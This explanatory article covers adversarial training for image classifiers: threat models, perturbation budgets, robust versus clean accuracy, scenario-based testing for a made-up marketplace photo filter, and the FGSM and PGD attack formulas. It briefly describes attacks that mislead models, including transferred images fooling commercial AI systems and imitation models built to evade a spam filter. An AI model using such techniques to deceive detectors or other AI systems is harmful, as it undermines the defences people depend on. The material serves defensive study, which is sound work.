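# Adversarial training: using test scenarios to balance accuracy and robustness

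## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer alters training inputs so that the current model gets them wrong, then trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. As the model changes, the developer looks for new alterations that cause errors. The trained model is usually more robust to such alterations but somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Most of the evidence about this trade-off, and most of the vocabulary, comes from work on image classifiers.

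A classifier takes an input (for an image, a list of pixel values), computes a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck", and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. It is low when the correct label has a clear lead and high when a wrong one does. For each weight or pixel value, the gradient of the loss gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply it rises. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes an attack as the same kind of calculation, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

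### The first reports

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The idea is older than deep learning. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces early instances to 2004, when researchers showed that such inputs existed for the simple classifiers in spam filters. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to construct them efficiently by following a gradient.

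One of those groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), gave the phenomenon its name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a deep network classified correctly, picked a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. Finding the exact smallest change is hard, so they used an approximate search. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that people could barely see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest the year before, labels every altered image an ostrich.

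Adversarial changes cause errors because of their direction, which random noise almost never shares, rather than because networks are fragile to any disturbance. In the same experiments, on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average change of about 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 0.3, more than five times as large, made the same network misclassify only 5% of images. Even with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half were still classified correctly.

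Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples can transfer between models. They tested examples built against one model on others that differed from it in structure or only in a training setting. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of models. The highest rate was between two models with the same structure, while rates between models with different structures reached about 48%. Examples also transferred between models trained on separate halves of the data. An attacker can therefore cause errors in a model without access to it, though much less reliably.

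### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that even a simple linear classifier has adversarial examples if its inputs contain enough values. Such a classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or 3,072 values in all. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may shift each value by at most 8/255, about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

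To push the score up, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each shift moves the score by 0.01 × 0.031, or roughly 0.0003, which is negligible. But all 3,072 shifts push the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog", an image that starts at −0.5 ends at about +0.46, and its label changes from dog to cat. In general, the score can move by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest shift per value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The total is slightly smaller when some pixel values are already at the end of their scale and can't move further. Because the total grows with n, the same shift per pixel has a larger effect on the score of a larger image.

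The arithmetic also explains why random noise is a weak attack. If the attacker chose the sign of each shift at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.017, some 55 times less than under the deliberate attack. A developer who tests a model with random noise therefore learns very little about how it will perform against an adversary.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. They showed that an attack that takes little computation, and is exactly optimal against a linear model, also worked on neural networks. One digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This makes the linear explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is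 complete, since an attack can succeed for more than one reason. Measuring robustness doesn't require settling the cause, but it does have to account for the large effect that many small coordinated changes can have.

### Saying what the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Any claim that a model is robust therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove by experiment or trivially easy to disprove.

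An attacker may try to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). In some applications, only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware author wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, but has no use for a harmless program being classified as malicious.

The threat model usually limits how much the attacker can change the image. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the size of the change is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

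The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. With this budget, the attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8 on the original scale, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers skip the division and write the same budget as ε = 8.

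The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. The attacker could use all of it on one value, moving it half the length of the scale, or spread it evenly, moving each value by a little over two steps out of 255. Against the linear classifier above, the best attack with this budget shifts the score by about 0.28, compared with 0.96 under the ℓ∞ budget. The two budgets set different tests, so a robustness result for one can't substitute for a result for the other.

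These numbers are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, adopted budgets that earlier researchers had chosen so that no permitted change should alter the correct label. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Nobody derived the budgets from the behaviour of real attackers, who have no reason to stay within them. A malware author, for example, can rewrite most of a program as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That seems right, and it means that a good result under a norm budget is necessary for security but far from sufficient.

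The two standard assumptions about what an attacker knows are white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradient directly. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights. Black-box attackers often rely on transfer. For example, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) crafted altered images on openly available models and found that the images reliably misled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

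Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model, even for models whose weights are secret. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues also cite the old rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works.

All of these attacks alter inputs to a trained model, which NIST calls evasion. Adversarial training, in the sense used here, defends against evasion. Poisoning attacks happen earlier, for instance when an adversary adds corrupted examples to the training data, and have their own defences.

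### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) relates the two through the size of the smallest change to each test input that makes the model wrong, counted as zero if the model is already wrong. The ideal robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs for which this size is greater than ε. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Plotting it against ε gives the model's robustness curve.

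The trouble is that nobody can compute the smallest change exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore run an attack and count how often it succeeds. A success settles the matter for that image, because the altered picture is there to inspect. A failure may mean that no harmful change exists within the budget, or that the attack missed it. So a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a flattering one. (Certification methods approach from below, by proving that no permitted change can alter the answer, but the resulting bounds are often far too low.)

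A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that set the pattern for modern adversarial training. They tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model against a series of attacks, all with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| How the attacker computes the changes | Accuracy of the model |
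|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| On an undefended version of the network, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| On an independently trained copy of the network, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| On the model itself, 1 step | 56.1% |
| On the model itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| On the model itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Every attacked row uses the same model and perturbation budget, yet measured robustness ranges from 86% to under 46%. A vendor who wrote "86% robust at 8/255" on a data sheet would be reporting a real measurement, but the customer would learn almost nothing from it.

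Standard attacks are meant to prevent this. The leaderboard RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, and lists the model from Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%. Even a standard attack can miss adversarial examples. One entry from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when testers also tried input changes computed on the earlier model it was built from. Scionis and colleagues observe that a high score under a fixed set of attacks may come from a strong defence or a poor attack, and that the score alone is not enough to tell which. They also show that robustness curves can cross, so the better of two models at 8/255 may be the worse at a larger budget. A robust accuracy figure is therefore usable only when reported with its attack, norm and budget, as in 44.04% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

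The undefended model on the same leaderboard, trained in the ordinary way, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Out of 10,000 images, it gets 9,478 right without an attack and none under attack. The adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues gets 8,714 right without an attack and 4,404 under attack. Adversarial training appears to have added 4,404 correct answers under attack and lost 764 on ordinary images, though the comparison is rough because the two networks differ somewhat in size.

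The trade-off has improved since. In April 2026 the leaderboard's top entry, trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues even found that adversarial training slightly improved their digit classifier on ordinary images. Such cases are exceptions. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with undefended ones and found an average loss of clean accuracy on every benchmark. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on where the model will be used. Hardly anyone has a motive to attack a program that sorts family photographs, so 764 extra errors in 10,000 are simply a loss there. In a filter that spammers probe every day, the undefended model's 0.0% robust accuracy may matter most. Someone has to decide how much robust accuracy a model needs, and against which attacks, and can't do so from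 leaderboard scores alone.

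## Writing the test scenarios

Developers can make that decision by writing test scenarios. Each one describes either an attacker or an ordinary condition of use, and specifies a set of test inputs, a measure of failure and a pass mark.

Developers should write the test scenarios before any training. Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of alteration used in training, so developers need to know which kinds matter before they choose what to train on. Writing the scenarios early also keeps the team from changing the standard to suit the results. A team whose best model withstands 44% of attacks can easily persuade itself that 40% was always enough, and a team whose model fails against stickers may decide that stickers were never part of the threat. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits the defence's designers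 stated, which is a fair rule as long as the designers stated those limits before they saw the results.

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to screen sellers' photos for prohibited goods. Sellers create 100,000 listings a day, each with one photo, and the classifier labels each photo "allowed" or "prohibited". Staff examine the photos labeled "prohibited", and the rest go live. The marketplace and its numbers are invented, but the problem is similar to the "content troll" attack described in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), in which someone tries to get objectionable pictures onto a social media service.

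### The fields of a scenario

A scenario with an attacker starts from the specific error the attacker wants the model to make. For example, a seller of banned knives wants them labeled "allowed". Hardly anyone gains from having a harmless lamp flagged, except perhaps a rival seller, who would need a separate scenario. The attacker's goal also determines whether one specific item has to pass or any item will do. A seller with one knife must get that knife through, while a troll has the much easier task of trying hundreds of banned pictures until one passes.

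The next field is what the attacker knows. The marketplace can reasonably expect that most sellers don't have the model's weights, but it should assume they know how it trained the filter. Carlini and colleagues let a defender rely on a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Unlike an encryption key, which meets both conditions, a model's weights meet neither very well, because retraining is slow and an attacker can train an imitation on the model's answers.

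Access covers how inputs reach the model, how many the attacker can send and what comes back. The email security company Proofpoint used to attach its spam model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how security researchers sent the service many emails, trained an imitation of the model on the outputs, and used the imitation to design emails that would evade the original. More tries also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each altered photo has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, a seller with five tries has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of getting at least one through. With fifty tries, the probability is about 92%.

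The permitted changes are the kinds of alteration the attacker can make, such as cropping, blurring or adding a sticker, and the budget limits how much of each they can make. The measure of failure has to match the attacker's goal. For the marketplace, it is the share of attacked listings that get prohibited goods through within the permitted tries. Robust accuracy over all photos would also count lamps wrongly flagged as prohibited, an error no attacker is trying to cause.

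The expected attack share is the fraction of inputs that come from attackers. The marketplace could estimate it by having staff inspect a random sample of listings, including those that passed the filter. Here it's 1%, or 1,000 listings a day, counting repeated tries at the same listing once. The share matters because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on everyone's photos. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a robust model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers sent at least 7.1% of the inputs.

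Some errors are also more harmful than others. For a spam filter, losing an important email is worse than letting an advert through. For the marketplace, missing a prohibited listing is worse than wrongly flagging a photo, because a prohibited listing that goes live costs it perhaps $50, while a wrongly flagged photo costs perhaps $1 in staff time and delay.

The pass mark should depend on how many missed listings the rest of the system can handle. Suppose staff can remove 250 prohibited listings a day after they go live, and 50 of these will be plain, unaltered photos that the filter missed. Staff can then remove 200 of the 1,000 attacked listings, so the filter may miss at most 20% of them. This calculation doesn't depend on how well any model performs. The test also needs enough photos to show whether a model has met the mark. With 100 photos, a model with a true miss rate of 20% will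 usually score between 12% and 28%, while with 1,600 photos the range narrows to 18–22%.

### Rules taken from real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues objected that well over fifty recent papers on defences used much the same rules: the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small norm budget. Much of this work claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice. They proposed sorting attackers by the inputs each may submit.

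| What the attacker may submit | Example | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could notice | None that Gilmer and colleagues found convincing | |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers must still be able to enjoy the match |
| Any input that looks normal to a person | A banned visitor in disguise in front of a face-recognition camera | Guards must see nothing suspicious |
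| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, malware, objectionable pictures | The advert must be readable and the malware must run |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Only what the thief can build or show |

In the boxing example, the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a re-filmed television screen, so the pirate gains nothing from keeping the changes invisible. The marketplace's sellers are in a similar position, since a buyer who wants a banned knife won't mind a sticker in the corner of the photo.

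The standard example in the literature at the time was a stop sign subtly altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing stop signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. A classifier that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less accurately is not obviously an improvement.

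They also suggest checking any defence against a simple "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. The undefended CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard gets 5.2% of ordinary images wrong, and the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues gets 12.9% wrong. The attacker would need about 19 tries on average against the first and about 8 against the second. For a troll with a large stock of banned pictures, the adversarially trained model could be the easier target.

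Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with part of this. He argues that the standard test set doesn't match real conditions either, and that security depends on more than how often errors occur. It also matters how easily attackers can find an error, repeat it and reuse it on other models. A gradient attack on an undefended model succeeds so predictably that an attacker can count on it. Goodfellow thinks that assuming attackers never appear is usually too optimistic, and that assuming they are always there is usually too pessimistic. This is a good reason for the scenarios to include both unaltered and computed attacks, each with its own expected share.

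The little evidence about real attackers mostly supports the case for simple attacks. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a phishing detector in commercial use. The study found only small traces of adversarial inputs, none of which used a published attack method. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. For systems that watch network traffic for intruders, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as having observed no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection. Attackers can't see the model's gradients, and outsiders can't query the systems.

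This evidence is limited because a successful attack may leave no trace, and because a photo filter is easier to probe than an intrusion detector, since every seller learns whether a photo passed. Zhang and colleagues showed that images crafted on public models can mislead commercial systems, so a seller wouldn't need the marketplace's gradients. The scenarios should therefore include computed attacks, but probably only as a small share.

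### Deriving a budget

A realistic budget ends where further changes would defeat the attacker's purpose. A seller who blurs a photo of a knife has to stop while buyers can still tell what is for sale. The marketplace can find that point by blurring a few hundred photos at increasing strengths, asking people what each one shows, and setting the budget at the strongest blur at which, say, nine in ten people still recognise the goods. The same procedure works for cropping, tilting and covering part of the picture. Testers should then run the altered photos through the site's usual shrinking and compression, because an alteration that doesn't survive them is no use to the seller. The limit on tries depends on the account rules. If five rejections close an account, and opening another requires a new bank account, five tries is a fair assumption for most sellers.

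Budgets found this way can differ greatly from 8/255. Suppose buyers still recognise the goods when a sticker covers 10% of the photo. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 5,000 pixels, or a square 71 pixels wide, and the seller can give them any colour. The change can be as large as 1.0 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 32 times the 8/255 budget. Brightening the whole photo by a tenth of the scale also exceeds that budget, by a factor of about three. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under the usual norms, because dark pixels land where light ones were. A model could do well at 8/255 and still fail against all of these changes.

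The 8/255 budget is still used because the calculations are simple and laboratories can compare their results. Even Eykholt and colleagues, who criticise unrealistic assumptions about attackers, ran their experiments at ℓ∞ 8/255, using a set-up from earlier work. A developer may want to test at this budget to compare results, but should not choose it just because others have.

Carlini and colleagues note that the right way to measure a change also depends on the task. When the inputs are yes-or-no features, such as whether a program requests camera access, it makes more sense to count the features the attacker flips than to measure the largest change.

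### GARD and Armory

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme around scenario-based testing called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. In *GARD*, its description of the programme, the agency criticises existing defences for tending to work only against particular attacks, and says that common measures of robustness may have little to do with security. Researchers from IBM, MITRE, Google Research, the University of Chicago and the contractor Two Six Technologies built several public tools for the programme. The main one is Armory, a software testbed for running the same evaluation repeatedly on different defences. Another is APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of ordinary scenes containing printed adversarial patches, patterns designed to confuse an object detector when in view.

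*Scenarios*, the documentation for the Armory testbed, describes the system under test, the data, the attacker's goals and working conditions, and the measures of success for each scenario. Most entries also name standard attacks and a simple defence for comparison. Two of the fullest entries use scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

In the first scenario, a tracker follows several pedestrians through a video of a city street, and the attacker tries to degrade the tracking by placing a patch in the scene. Each video shows a green panel, which fixes the size and shape of the patch. The software draws the attacker's pattern onto the panel and matches the scene's lighting, roughly as if someone had printed the pattern and put it up. The attacker must prepare one pattern in advance and use it in every frame, although its position relative to the camera may change as the camera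 moves. Unlike an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, this one can change pixels inside the panel by any amount but can't change those outside it.

The score for this scenario, HOTA, combines detection accuracy (whether the tracker finds the pedestrians) and association accuracy (whether it keeps them apart from one frame to the next). HOTA is the geometric mean of the two, averaged over several thresholds for how closely a detection must fit. If detection accuracy is 0.64 and association accuracy is 0.36, the score at one such threshold is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. If a patch makes the tracker confuse people, cutting association accuracy to 0.16 without affecting detection, the score falls to 0.32, but a test of detection alone would show no change.

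The second scenario concerns a detector that identifies common objects in street-level and overhead images. Some versions of the detector use a depth reading for each pixel as well as colour, and the attacker must then alter both. Otherwise, the system could easily defend itself by relying on whichever sensor the attacker left alone. Armory lists an overall score for finding and labelling objects, along with separate rates for objects that the detector misses, mislabels, or reports where none exist. The separate rates are useful because the errors have different consequences. For example, a car may hit a pedestrian it fails to detect, but will brake for no reason if it detects one who isn't there.

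Neither scenario specifies an attack share, a cost of failure or a pass mark. That is reasonable for a research testbed, whose designers can't know where anyone will use the models. A developer who borrows an Armory scenario has to add those three values.

### Driving scenarios from a language model

People who write scenarios by hand tend to include only the dangers they have thought of. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a language model to widen the range. Their system, ScenGE, starts from a description of a harmless scene, such as a car turning a corner. The language model uses a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that commonly precede crashes to create a road user who endangers the car, such as a pedestrian who steps out from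 behind a parked truck. Software then turns the description into a program that runs in CARLA.

A second stage adds ten background vehicles and picks the four with the most influence on the encounter. It adjusts their paths step by step along a gradient, much as an image attack adjusts pixels, so that they crowd the car and block its view of the danger. A penalty on jerky movement keeps the traffic believable. Adjusting six vehicles caused fewer collisions than adjusting four, possibly because the car responded to the extra interference by driving cautiously.

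Liu and colleagues tested three driving algorithms on 800 scenarios from each of six generating methods. The cars collided in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios and 75.1% of those from ChatScene, the next-highest method, a gap of 6.9 percentage points. The paper's headline increase of 31.96% is the gap in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the other five methods.

Scenarios can easily produce a high collision rate if no driver could survive them or they would never occur, so the other checks matter more. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of the scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.77 out of 5 on average. The team also recreated two scenarios with a real vehicle on a closed road, running each one 15 times. The vehicle failed to react in time to an emerging pedestrian in 11 runs and failed to avoid an accelerating scooter in 9.

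The team then trained one of the algorithms on the generated scenarios, using eight of the ten routes in each traffic situation and keeping two for testing. The car collided in 3.1% of the tests after training on ScenGE's scenarios, 4.3% after training on ChatScene's, and between 13.5% and 21.6% after training on those from the other four methods. The paper describes the 3.1% as a reduction, but it is the collision rate itself, and the comparison includes no car without the extra training. The drop was probably large, given how often untrained cars crashed in the main experiment, though that experiment averaged three algorithms over all the routes. Liu and colleagues did compare the original and trained models on 140 risky moments from recordings of real traffic, and the trained model's path was 21.7% closer to the recorded one.

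The car was tested on two new routes but in eight traffic situations it had already encountered, so the result is evidence more about new places than about new kinds of danger. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, says that such a system should be used as a tester only if it is sufficiently independent of the system under test and its simulated conditions cover those of real use. Both conditions seem right for scenario generators too. A developer who trains a car on one generator's scenarios should test it on scenarios from another source.

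### Ordinary use and held-out scenarios

Since adversarial training can make a model worse at its normal work, some scenarios should have no attacker. The most basic one uses typical inputs in the proportions expected in use. For the marketplace, that means a random sample of recent listings rather than the clean product photos a developer might download.

Rare groups need their own scenarios because an overall average can hide their errors. If antique kitchen tools make up 1% of listings and the filter wrongly flags 40% of them, the overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but the site becomes almost unusable for people who sell those tools. Testers should therefore measure failure by the error rate in the worst group. They also have to collect rare cases on purpose. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a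 fault that occurs once in a billion.

Other ordinary scenarios cover poor conditions, such as blur, dim light and heavy compression for photos, or fog, rain and snow for a car. These overlap with the attack scenarios, because a seller can blur a photo on purpose. Gilmer et al. (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under attack and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same cause, and they propose measuring error on noisy images as an easy additional test of any defence. Random noise is far too weak to stand in for an attacker, but a defence that makes a model worse on noisy images is suspect.

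The developer then has to decide which inputs to use for training, which for tuning (choosing settings and comparing versions) and which for the final test. One of Armory's datasets contains aerial and satellite images in 45 categories, with 500 images per category for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing. For the marketplace, all photos from one seller should go into the same set. Otherwise the model may get test photos right by recognising a seller's kitchen table from the training photos rather than by recognising the goods.

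This kind of split shows how a model handles new examples of familiar problems. To test it on unfamiliar ones, the developer needs held-out scenarios, built from types of attack or condition kept entirely out of training and tuning. Each scenario can serve as a final check only once. If the developer changes the model after a bad result and repeats the test, the scenario has become part of tuning.

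### Official requirements

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories provide a vocabulary for the first few fields of a scenario. The guidance is voluntary. It sets no pass marks and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that this depends too heavily on the application.

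Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing as high-risk. Providers must state a system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples, which the article names. The article doesn't define "appropriate" with a number, a perturbation norm or a perturbation budget.

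Technical standards were meant to supply more detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, cites the delay as one reason for easing the timetable. Under the original schedule, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 15 doesn't yet bind anyone. The marketplace has to set its own pass marks whether or not Article 15 applies to it, and the article probably won't apply even after those dates, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include screening photos of goods for sale.

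### Scenarios for the photo filter

The table lists eight scenarios for the marketplace, all with illustrative figures. In the attack scenarios, all the photos show prohibited goods, and the pass mark is the largest share of listings that may get through within the permitted tries. In every scenario, missing a prohibited listing costs $50 and wrongly flagging a legitimate one costs $1.

| Scenario | Attacker's knowledge and access | Changes and budget | Pass mark | Share of listings | Used for |
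|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical listings | No attacker | None | Flags at most 2% of allowed goods and misses at most 5% of prohibited ones | 90% | Training, tuning, final test |
| Unusual but allowed goods | No attacker | None | Flags at most 5% in the worst group | 4% | Training, tuning, final test |
| Poor photos | No attacker | Blur, dim light and compression, as in last year's uploads | Flags at most 4% of allowed goods and misses at most 10% of prohibited ones | 5% | Training, tuning, final test |
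| Simple edits | Sees only "accepted" or "rejected"; 5 tries | Cropping, blurring or tilting, while 9 buyers in 10 recognise the goods | At most 15% get through | 0.6% | Training, tuning, final test |
| Stickers and text | Sees only "accepted" or "rejected"; 5 tries | Any pattern over up to 10% of the photo | At most 20% get through | 0.2% | Training, tuning, final test |
| Downloaded evasion tool | Computes changes on a public model; 5 tries | ℓ∞ 16/255, the most graininess that buyers accept | At most 20% get through | 0.1% | Tuning, final test |
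| Leaked model | Has the weights; unlimited tries on a private copy | ℓ∞ 4/255, for comparison with published results | At most 50% get through | Close to 0% | Training, tuning, final test |
| Photo of a printout or screen | Sees only "accepted" or "rejected"; 5 tries | Any angle or lighting, while 9 buyers in 10 recognise the goods | At most 30% get through | 0.1% | Final test only (held out) |

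The marks fit the limits that the marketplace started with. A model that only just met them all would let through about 180 attacked listings a day, within the 200 that staff can handle, along with 50 unaltered photos of prohibited goods. It would also flag at least 3,900 photos a day for staff to examine, about 2,200 of them showing allowed goods, and the total would rise whenever rejected sellers tried again. Before anyone trains a model, the marketplace should check whether it has enough staff for that, and change the marks or hire more people if it doesn't.

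The leaked-model scenario has the loosest mark because it combines the best-informed attacker with the lowest expected share. If the weights did leak, the scenario would matter more and the marketplace should revise the share. The printout scenario needs the most discipline because developers could easily add such photos to the training set. Doing so would probably improve the filter, but they would then need another held-out scenario to test it against a trick that wasn't in its training data.

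## Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered every input as harmfully as the threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

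Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. S is the set of permitted changes, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average loss when every input has undergone the most harmful permitted change.

The developer chooses the model's weights to solve the outer minimisation. The attacker, who knows those weights, then solves the inner maximisation by picking a separate change for each input. Such problems belong to robust optimisation, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940. If a solution keeps the loss on an input low enough under the worst change in S, no change in S can make the model get that input wrong. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S.

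S can be defined without a norm budget. In the marketplace's sticker scenario, S contains every pattern that fits in the permitted area, and a program can search for harmful colours by following the gradient. Cropping and tilting have only a few parameters, so the program can try several random edits and keep the one with the highest loss.

### One training step

Training proceeds in batches, often of 128 or 256 images. For each batch, the program first holds the weights fixed and searches for the most harmful permitted change to each image. It then holds the altered images fixed and makes one ordinary update to the weights, using the original, correct labels:

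θ ← θ − η × (average over the batch of ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y))

∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the learning rate, which controls how much they change. The program searches for new alterations each time it reuses the same images, because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst.

The quickest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

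δ = ε × sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

∇x is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. Its sign is +1 where increasing a value raises the loss and −1 where decreasing it raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss, as in the attack on the linear classifier. When the loss curves within the permitted range, FGSM can produce an example whose loss is far below the maximum.

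Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α × sign(∇x L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The step size is α, and x(t) is the image after t steps. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Π is projection, which moves an image outside the permitted set to the nearest point in it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each value to within ε of its original and to the valid range from 0 to 1.

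In this example, α is 2/255 and ε is 8/255. The earlier pixel value of 120 can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128, the range set by ε. PGD usually starts from a random point in that range, such as 127.

1. The gradient for this value is positive, so the program adds 2 and gets 129. That is outside the range, and projection brings it back to 128.
2. The program recomputes the gradient on the altered image. The other 3,071 values have moved too, and the gradient for this one is now negative. The program subtracts 2 and gets 126, which is inside the range, so projection leaves it alone.

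After two steps the change is +6/255. FGSM would have computed one gradient, at the original image, and moved directly to 112 or 128, with no later step to correct the direction.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection works on the whole image at once. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) uses a step of length α along the gradient rather than its sign. If the total change is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε, keeping its direction. For example, if ε is 0.5 and the change has length 0.8, the projection multiplies every pixel's change by 0.625.

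### Why training at the worst point works

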